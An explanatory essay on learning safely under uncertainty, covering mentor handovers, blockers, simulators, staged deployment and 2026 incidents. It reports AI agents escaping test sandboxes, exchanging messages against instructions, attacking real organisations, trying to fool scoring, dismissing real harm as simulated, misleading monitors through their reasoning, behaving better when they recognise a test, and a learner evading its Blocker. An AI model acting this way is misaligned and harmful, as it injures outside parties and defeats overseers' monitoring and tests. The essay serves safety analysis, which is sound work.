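The expected number of steps on which the agent hands control to a mentor for safety stays below a constant, however long the run. That constant can be large. It is about 690,000 when *L* is 99, the discount is 1% per step and the true world has a prior probability of 1 in 2^100. The agent also hands over control at random times so that mentors can explore, which takes on the order of *T*^(2/3) log *T* steps. With the same discount and the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, a mentor would be exploring about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% of the time around the trillionth.

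In return, the agent's own policy never causes certain events unless a mentor has caused them first. The guarantee covers any event that a sufficiently short program can recognize from the record of what has happened, such as the robot entering a canal. However, each extra bit of program length doubles the required *L*, and the limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to *L*. Covering events that take 20 more bits to describe would therefore raise both *L* and the limit about a millionfold. The guarantee also weakens each time a mentor causes the event, so the agent can pick up a mentor's bad habits.

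Ebtekar and Cohen note that no computer can run the ideal agent, and that it treats good surprises the same way as bad ones. The agent may be unable to achieve superhuman results that no mentor can achieve. It might also build a successor without the same safeguards.

Any real version would have to rely on a learned approximation, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how this could go wrong. A learned model's errors can be concentrated in situations that were rare in training, and an agent that plans with the model tends to choose the ones whose value the model overestimates. Suppose no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in training, and the model's excess prediction error in training is 0.001 bits per run. Suwandi's bound then allows estimated values on a scale from 0 to 1 to be wrong by up to about 0.06.

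With *L* at 99, the Golden Handcuffs scale is 100 times as wide, so this seemingly harmless error could be nearly 6, while the gap between the best possible value and the threshold for handing over is only 2. Suwandi shows that a more cautious threshold can prevent missed handovers, but with an error this large the agent would always have to hand over. Suwandi also gives an example in which an approximate agent hands over at the right moments and still fails to avoid the bad event.

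### Learning limits from safe demonstrations

People can also help in advance by demonstrating safe behaviour. Suppose an experienced courier always walks around a frozen pond, although crossing it would be shorter. If the courier is trying to be quick, the pond is probably dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu use this reasoning in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026).

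The learner first uses an expert's demonstrations to build a model of how actions change the situation. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions within that model and picks out the versions that would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed up this extra reward, the learner assumes that these versions break some limit. It trains a neural network to recognize similar situations as unsafe, without anyone having to break the limit in reality.

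Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ICSDICE, an earlier one that also learns from data that may include violations. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations. In the best case, it averaged 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. In four simulated mazes, it still broke the limit on 4% to 9% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations were due to poor steering, since even a controller that knew the true limits broke them on up to 6% of steps by clipping corners.

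The learned limit can be wrong in either direction. In one task, a robot had to stay to the right of a line at −3. From a single demonstration, a simpler version of the method placed the line at −2.05, which ruled out some safe ground. ICSDICE placed it at −3.99, which allowed the robot into forbidden territory.

The method assumes that the expert behaves optimally and that the learner knows what the expert is trying to achieve. If the courier avoids the pond out of habit, the learner will infer a danger that doesn't exist. The learner may also miss real dangers that the expert never had to avoid. If the courier has no deliveries near the quay, the learner has no reason to think that the quay is dangerous.

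### Blocking dangerous actions as they happen

An older and more direct approach is to have a person watch the learner and stop each dangerous action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They prohibited certain outcomes, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. They call these "catastrophes", but "violations" is more accurate because nothing in an Atari game is irreparable.

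In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the learner was about to commit a violation, the person substituted a safe action and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the job.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well and never committed a violation. Learners without oversight committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. The results were worse in Road Runner, where the learner was not supposed to lose a life on the first level. The death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

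An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare only at first. The game rewarded dying at the right moment, because the learner then repeated part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't intervene because this position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Random exploration and the reward for dying were enough to get past the Blocker, without any intent to fool it.

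Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received a large penalty for violations but had nobody to block them. These learners never stopped committing violations. In Pong, this was because a learner that had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough gradually forgot the penalty as training continued. A learner that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted about one violation per 100 games, but the attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. A deployed system may therefore need its blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

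The labour adds up quickly. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted violation, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of them. That comes to

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds,

or a little over four hours. A learner that already knew to avoid the zone would attempt a violation only once in about 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. So the safer the learner is to begin with, the longer it takes to train its Blocker. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching.

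### What human supervisors have to get right

Blocking demands more of a person than mentoring does, because a blocker has to recognize every dangerous action in time, while a mentor only has to know something safe to do. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize the danger. A person who mentors well could therefore still fail to block such a sequence.

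The mentor has to be safe, because the guarantees only compare the learner with its mentor. Even a learner with no regret is as likely as its mentor to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

The mentor must also be available and answer quickly enough. In the theory, nothing changes until the mentor answers. A delivery robot can often stop and wait, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in the two seconds that a safety driver might need to take over. If nobody answers, the learner has to abstain, as Liaw and Plaut's does, but abstaining is safe only if the learner has a safe fallback. Somebody also has to pay for the mentor's time, which matters if regulators require a human fallback.

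The learner also has to ask for help before harm becomes unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues chose violations that a person could prevent at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, if a robot calls for help only when its wheels start to slip on a steep ramp, it may be too late for even an excellent mentor to help.

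A safety driver can watch the road constantly instead of waiting for the car to signal for help, but this gets harder as the car improves. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person watching the experienced Pong agent would wait about 22 hours on average between attempted violations. No one is likely to stay alert for that long.

A supervising doctor usually has more time. An AI system that reads scans can ask about an unfamiliar one before anybody operates, and each scan involves one decision rather than thousands. But the mentor model requires the doctor to answer independently. If the doctor sees the system's proposal first and approves it, the system may learn nothing beyond what it proposed.

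None of these papers measures how often a safety driver or supervising doctor misses an error. The closest evidence comes from Road Runner. After the early Blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on its 20,000 training frames. When they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell 20-fold. The overseers were two of the researchers, who knew exactly what to look for and were watching a slowed-down game. Real supervisors may be better trained for their jobs, but few have such an easy task, so it would be unwise to assume they catch nearly everything.

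Finally, the learner has to notice that it needs help. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues in effect rely on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which the researchers describe as a major open problem. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the learner would need a measure of similarity that placed the two spots far apart. Likewise, a robot that judges by camera images needs a measure that places ice far from wet asphalt, or it won't ask for help before driving onto the ice.

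Better sensors could fix the problem with ice, but some dangers give no sign that a sensor could detect. After clearing thousands of ordinary scraps of paper, the litter robot has no reason to ask about a scrap that is the only print of a photograph.

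## Learning about danger in simulators and sandboxes

A delivery robot could learn about ice without a mentor, and without hurting anyone, by first practicing in a simulator, a model of the world in which a system can fail without real consequences. The robot's software steers a simulated robot down icy ramps, knocks over simulated pedestrians and changes its policy after each accident. Engineers then load the finished policy into a real robot. The software still commits the violations that trial and error requires, but restarting the program undoes them. A real machine could not be allowed the two million practice episodes that Castellano and colleagues gave their robot.

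The weakness of this method is that the learner finds out what is dangerous in the simulator, which may differ from what is dangerous in the real world.

### How small errors add up

A perfect simulator would give the right probability for everything that could happen next. The usual measure of a simulator's error is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If a robot braking on wet leaves slips 3% of the time in reality and 2% of the time in the simulator, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, the error for that action is one percentage point. Let *e* be the largest such error over all situations and actions.

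Now imagine the same policy running in both worlds from the same starting point. Because the probabilities differ by at most *e*, we can pair up the random outcomes so that both robots reach the same next situation with probability at least 1 − *e*. If they do, the policy chooses its next action in the same way in both worlds, and the argument applies again to the next step. Over *H* steps, the chance that the two runs ever come apart is at most

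1 − (1 − *e*)^*H* ≤ *He*.

As long as the runs in the two worlds match, harm happens in both or in neither, so the chance of harm over the whole run differs between the worlds by at most *He*.

If *e* is one in a million and a delivery takes 10,000 steps, *He* is 0.01, or one percentage point. A robot that has an accident on 0.1% of simulated deliveries could then have one on up to 1.1% of real ones. A fleet that makes 1,500 deliveries a day could have 15 more accidents a day than the simulator predicts. To predict the chance of any accident in a year of 235,000 deliveries to within five percentage points, the error per step would have to be below about 1 in 47 billion.

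The bound is a worst case, but an ordinary flaw comes close to it. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that strikes once in a million steps, the real robot meets that hazard on 0.995% of its deliveries. Other flaws do no harm. A simulator that gives every passing car the wrong colour has a very large error in total variation, yet it might predict every collision correctly. Engineers can get a more useful figure by comparing the simulator with reality only on the features that matter for safety, but they have to know which features matter.

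### Errors that more data can't fix

Some errors shrink as engineers collect measurements. Suppose the robot slips on 10% of the patches of wet leaves it crosses. After 100 test crossings, an estimate of that rate is typically off by about three percentage points, and after 10,000 by about 0.3. The error falls with the square root of the number of crossings, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 90 billion crossings. Using physics is much quicker, since a few measurements of weight and friction let engineers calculate stopping distances for a range of speeds.

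Data can't help in the same way with a hazard that nobody thought to model. A simulator built for a warm city may contain no ice, in which case the simulated robot will never slip on it, however many deliveries it makes. More real data from the same city will improve how the simulator handles other conditions, but not ice. If a real robot slips on half the icy patches it crosses and the simulated one never slips, *e* is at least 0.5 and the bound is useless after two steps.

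Engineers can randomly vary the simulator's friction, lighting and sensor noise so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. This prepares the robot for ice only if the simulated friction goes as low as that of ice.

A simulator can also include every part of a hazard but be wrong about how often the parts occur together. Serve Robotics blamed its bus shelter crash on three sensors failing at once. Suppose each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000. If a simulator treats these failures as independent, all three will fail together on one trip in a billion. If a single fault actually disables all three on one trip in 100,000, the simulator understates the danger by a factor of 10,000.

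Training magnifies the effect of a simulator's mistakes, because the learner tends to settle on whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that works only because of those mistakes. If simulated tyres grip slightly too well at one angle, a learner rewarded for speed will take corners at that angle. Suwandi described the same problem in agents that plan with a learned model.

Simulators can still be very useful. The safe policy that protected Wendl and colleagues' real race car came from a simulator. But the car did far better after training in reality, so there was a lot it had not learned in simulation. Some of that gap probably reflects caution built into the safe policy rather than errors in the simulated physics. The car also drove on a simple course, where the designers could anticipate most things that might go wrong. Problems on Chicago's pavements are harder to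 foresee, and regulators who accept virtual tests have reason to ask for evidence that the simulator is credible.

### Writing safety rules from one-bit warnings

Language models can learn about danger from far fewer failures than the simulated robots above, at least in small test worlds. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (April 2026), Gallego had two models work out hidden safety rules from warnings that gave no reasons. Each experiment ran for three rounds.

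1. The model plans a complete sequence of moves for each of several attempts at a task.
2. After each attempt, it sees its reward and a list of the steps that were dangerous. The list doesn't show why a step was dangerous or how bad it was.
3. The model compares the attempts and writes up to ten rules in plain English for the next round.

The model's weights never change and it has no other memory, so everything it has learned is in the rules, which a person can read, check and correct.

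Five of the test worlds were grids. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box straight down traps it permanently in a corner and lowers a score the agent never sees by ten points. The safe detour lowers the visible reward by two points. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered two warnings in the first round and none afterwards. Under its new rules, entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe, both of which were correct.

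By the last round, Claude's median number of warnings was zero in all five grids. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well, although one of its runs triggered 26 warnings in a boat-racing game. Both models also reached zero in five written scenarios, such as migrating a database.

Gallego compared this with a version in which the model reflected on its reward but received no warnings. In the boat race, Claude was safe by default and scored 20 on the hidden measure, but its median score was −10 after it reflected on reward alone. Gallego calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. However, Claude's visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it looks more like a failed shortcut. The comparison is also flawed because this version received the message "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even dangerous ones, and that false reassurance may have contributed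 to the result.

A lack of warnings also didn't always mean that the agent was safe. In another grid, a forbidden tile offers a shortcut, and a supervisor is present half the time. The safe route scores 41, but Claude's median score in the last round was 25, with a median of zero warnings. The warnings were for penalties hidden from the agent, so crossing the tile while the supervisor was present didn't trigger one, because that penalty was visible.

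When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, though the loss ranged from zero in two grids to 59% in the one with the supervisor. The models could often recognize that a warning was probably noise if it came and went for the same move. Gallego did not test missed warnings. These seem more dangerous, because a learner has no reason to write a rule about a hazard that never triggers a warning.

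The experiments provide little evidence about open environments. The grids were tiny, and the models received a full description of how each one worked. With shorter descriptions, the models couldn't find alternative routes and the warnings didn't help. The warnings were also immediate and, apart from the deliberate noise, correct. On a real pavement, somebody would have to recognize each dangerous action as it happened, as the human overseers did in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments.

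The rules may not transfer to other settings either. One grid has a button that disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. Claude correctly learned to avoid the button, but its rule described the button's square as a hazard and didn't mention interruption. An agent with this rule would have no reason to leave a different off switch alone. Finally, the agent broke the hidden rules before it learned them. This doesn't matter when a simulated box gets stuck in a corner, but a bad migration may leave a real database unrecoverable.

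### When a test does real harm

Developers also test language models in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated to keep a system's actions from affecting the outside world. Unlike a simulator, where the dangers are imaginary, a sandbox runs real software on real machines, so other people are safe only as long as the isolation holds.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

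The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

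Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If anyone downloaded that data while it was public, this part of the incident may have been a small catastrophe in Plaut and colleagues' sense, because a company can't undo the leak the way it can replace stolen credentials.

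OpenAI had early signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired the service without realizing what the activity meant, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had already publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the version in use by August would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

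Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Many agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system instead of giving up. They had nothing like the safe fallback that Liaw and Plaut give their learner.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is building more tightly isolated sandboxes and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

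OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, so checking only a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed all six. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

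In these cases, Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing company had left the connection on from the start. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

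Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since added monitors that halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set security requirements for outside testers and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to Axios.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. AISI had given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6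 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted, so by the OECD's definition this was a hazard rather than an incident. It concluded that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. This standard is hard to meet because a capable agent, unlike the ice in a robot's simulator, can look for gaps in its test environment, as OpenAI's did.

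The developers in these cases were in much the same position as the robot on the icy pavement. They ran the tests because they didn't know how dangerous the models were, and they removed safeguards to get a clear answer. Testing is a form of exploration, and here it harmed people outside the companies.

### Taking the real world for a simulation

Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on the configuration error, since Claude had reason to think that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, and now describes Claude as biased towards interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and as reckless in pursuing its task.

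The clearest evidence for this comes from Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in simulated versions of the AISI test. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less pronounced results for other companies' models.

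Such reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but it suggests that training in simulators may have contributed. Many of Claude's training tasks involve imitation websites and applications, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by claiming that the environment was fake. Learning in a simulator is safe because failures there do no real harm, but a system may keep treating failure as harmless when it acts in the real world.

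The model of copied agents by Brennan and colleagues shows how a sandbox can select behaviour that fails badly elsewhere. In a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, the copies of an agent that do best are those that always put the task first. Suppose these copies move to a setting where, on each occasion, there is a 20% chance that people reward good conduct instead and discard every copy that ignores it. All the copies would be discarded the first time this happened, so the chance that any last ten occasions is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real developers would retrain a model rather than discard every copy, but the sandbox would still have selected the wrong behaviour.

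Better simulated tasks can correct some of this. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a partly finished Mythos 5 with a larger set of such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

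Anthropic also built a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the software running the exercise pushed the models towards bad behaviour, and whenever a model did harm, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 has also made that claim when it was false.

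### Behaving better in a test

A system may also behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, and then behave worse after release. The bound *He* gives no protection against this. If the system can observe any clue that it is in a simulator, that clue has a probability of 1 in the simulator and 0 in reality, so the error *e* is 1 however accurate the simulated physics is.

Suppose a system recognizes 90% of tests and never breaks a safety limit in those. In the other 10%, and after release, it breaks one in 1% of runs. Testers will see violations in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the rate after release. Running more tests will make their estimate more precise but won't correct this error. If the system recognized every test, they would see no violations and couldn't distinguish it from a harmless system. They would be in the same position as the learner in Heaven or Hell, who gets useful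 evidence only after choosing.

Current models recognize many tests. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 in November. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, tools for reading the model's internal state suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior. The figure for three slightly older models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

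One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a test that this model recognized could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

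Tests can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which the July tests left out. To learn how often a released product will do harm, a developer therefore has to test the whole product as well as the bare model.

Tests often miss a danger because nobody thought to include the conditions that produce it, just as a simulator for a warm city would leave out ice. This can happen whether or not the system recognizes the test. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because nobody had thought to combine an impossible hacking task with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Anthropic has since added such a test and says that other gaps probably remain.

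Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a test lasts. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged only while Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute argues that testing before release is still necessary, but that developers should rely more on releasing a system in stages and monitoring it.

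## Staged deployment and what a clean record proves

Staged deployment means releasing a system to more users, places or tasks in steps, with each step depending on the record so far. This limits exposure to dangers that the tests before release missed, because only people within reach of the current stage can be harmed. A delivery company might start with ten robots on five level streets and record every slip and collision for a month. It would decide in advance what record would lead it to add streets, stop, or go back to the previous stage. If the robots couldn't handle ice, ten of them would be on the streets the first icy morning instead of ten thousand.

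The driverless taxi company Waymo, a sister company of Google, follows a roughly staged process when it enters a new city. According to its published updates, a specialist rides along at first. The cars then drive without one, carrying employees, then riders from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, more than 100,000 invited riders used the service between February and August 2026 before it opened to everyone. In Dallas, the service opened to everyone before driverless freeway tests began.

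A deployment stage protects people only if the system stays inside it. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, in October 2025, when Waymo had cleared only some of its cars for freeways, a routing error sent an uncleared car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane just past a freeway entrance because there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street, but it was dangerous there.

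### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without an incident. A trial could be a delivery, a mile or a conversation. If each trial has the same chance *p* of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after such a record, we can set this chance at 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

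The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one fleet in 20 would get through 1,000 deliveries without an incident. One incident raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The chance that the rate is below 3 in 1,000 also depends on how plausible a high rate was to begin with, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

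The assumption of independence can fail badly, because many copies of a system often share the same software. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. In early April, according to Understanding AI, its cars appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, including on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. For a failure that hits the whole fleet at once, a day of service is one trial, however many miles the cars drive that day. Three years without a shutdown would be about 1,100 trials, and the upper bound on the shutdown rate would still be about one a year.

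Future trials also have to resemble past ones for a clean record to predict safety. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety statistics get no appreciable snow, so its record provides very little evidence about driving on ice. A system that behaved well only until it had more users or more freedom would also have a clean record until then.

### How fast a deployment can grow

Say a company has a clean record of *n* trials and wants to add *m* more in the next stage. By the rule of three, its incident rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which would mean an expected *m* × 3/*n* incidents in that stage. To keep this number at one or fewer, the company can add at most *n*/3 trials, or 333 after 1,000 clean deliveries.

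The total then grows by a third per stage. To get from 1,000 trials to 275 million, the company needs

ln(275,000) / ln(4/3) ≈ 43.5,

or 44 stages. With one stage a month, that would take three years and eight months. The table shows how the number of stages depends on the risk that the company accepts.

| Trials added in each stage | Worst-case expected incidents in that stage | Stages from 1,000 to 275 million |
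|---|---|---|
| *n*/300 | 0.01 | About 3,760 |
| *n*/3 | 1 | 44 |
| *n* (doubling) | 3 | 19 |
| 9*n* (tenfold growth) | 27 | 6 |

The company should not expect 44 incidents from 44 stages, because the worst case can't hold at every stage. A system with a true incident rate of 3 in 1,000 would have about a 0.15% chance of completing the next four stages without an incident.

Stages have to be small because the company doesn't learn of harm immediately. If it did, and could stop every robot at once, it could grow as fast as it liked and have only one incident before stopping. But the first two organizations that Anthropic reached after its models broke into their systems hadn't noticed anything. Each stage should therefore be small enough that the company can tolerate all the incidents that might happen before it hears about the first.

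The calculation also doesn't help with the first 1,000 trials, because there is no record yet from which to calculate a bound. Those trials need another justification, such as a safety driver or simulator tests. For catastrophes, even one expected incident per stage is far too many, and the first row of the table shows how much a stricter limit slows growth.

### The 275-million-mile test

The figure of 275 million comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

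3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. They also pointed out that the better the cars get, the harder it is to measure how safe they are, because there are so few failures to count.

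Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has covered roughly this distance without human drivers. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, they will have passed 275 million in early July. But Waymo drove most of those miles as a public taxi service, so it gathered most of the evidence after release.

Even so, Waymo hasn't passed RAND's test, and the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was leaving the road to park, landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but a fair comparison with the national death rate has to count this death, because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The national rate also covers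 rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's statistics cover city streets.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe harm, which is more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are the company's own figures, but other researchers can check them against public crash reports.

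The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found similar results in an independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have caused less harm than average human drivers in these cities.

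Its competitors don't publish their mileage, so we can't say the same about them. Tesla, for instance, reported no injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. That record would be impressive over 100 million miles but would prove almost nothing over 100,000, and nobody outside the company can work out a bound on its injury crash rate without knowing the mileage.

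### Evidence from before the first mile

The rule of three leaves out what engineers know about a system before release. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor makes a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

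For a record with no deaths, the least favourable assumption is that the car is either exactly 100 times safer than human drivers or only just worse than they are. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safer and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident, so the record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths if it is safer, compared with 47% if it is worse. Dividing 99 by 47 gives 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough, instead of 275 million.

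If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the record has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The prior belief can therefore cut the required mileage to a quarter or nearly double it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple backup systems that bring a car safely to a stop, since engineers can verify these more thoroughly than a neural network.

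In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply similar reasoning to staged deployment. They propose keeping a release's risk acceptable while safe operation builds the confidence needed to expand it.

A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose we are 90% sure that a system will never cause a certain kind of incident, and we assume the worst about the other 10%. The chance of an incident in the first stage could then be as high as 10%. After a clean record of any length, the chance of an incident while the company doubles that record is at most about 2.6%. The chance falls because a very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one probably won't fail soon. If we start only 50% sure, the limit is about 17%. The rule of three, which assumes no prior confidence, gives an upper limit of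 three expected incidents during the same doubling.

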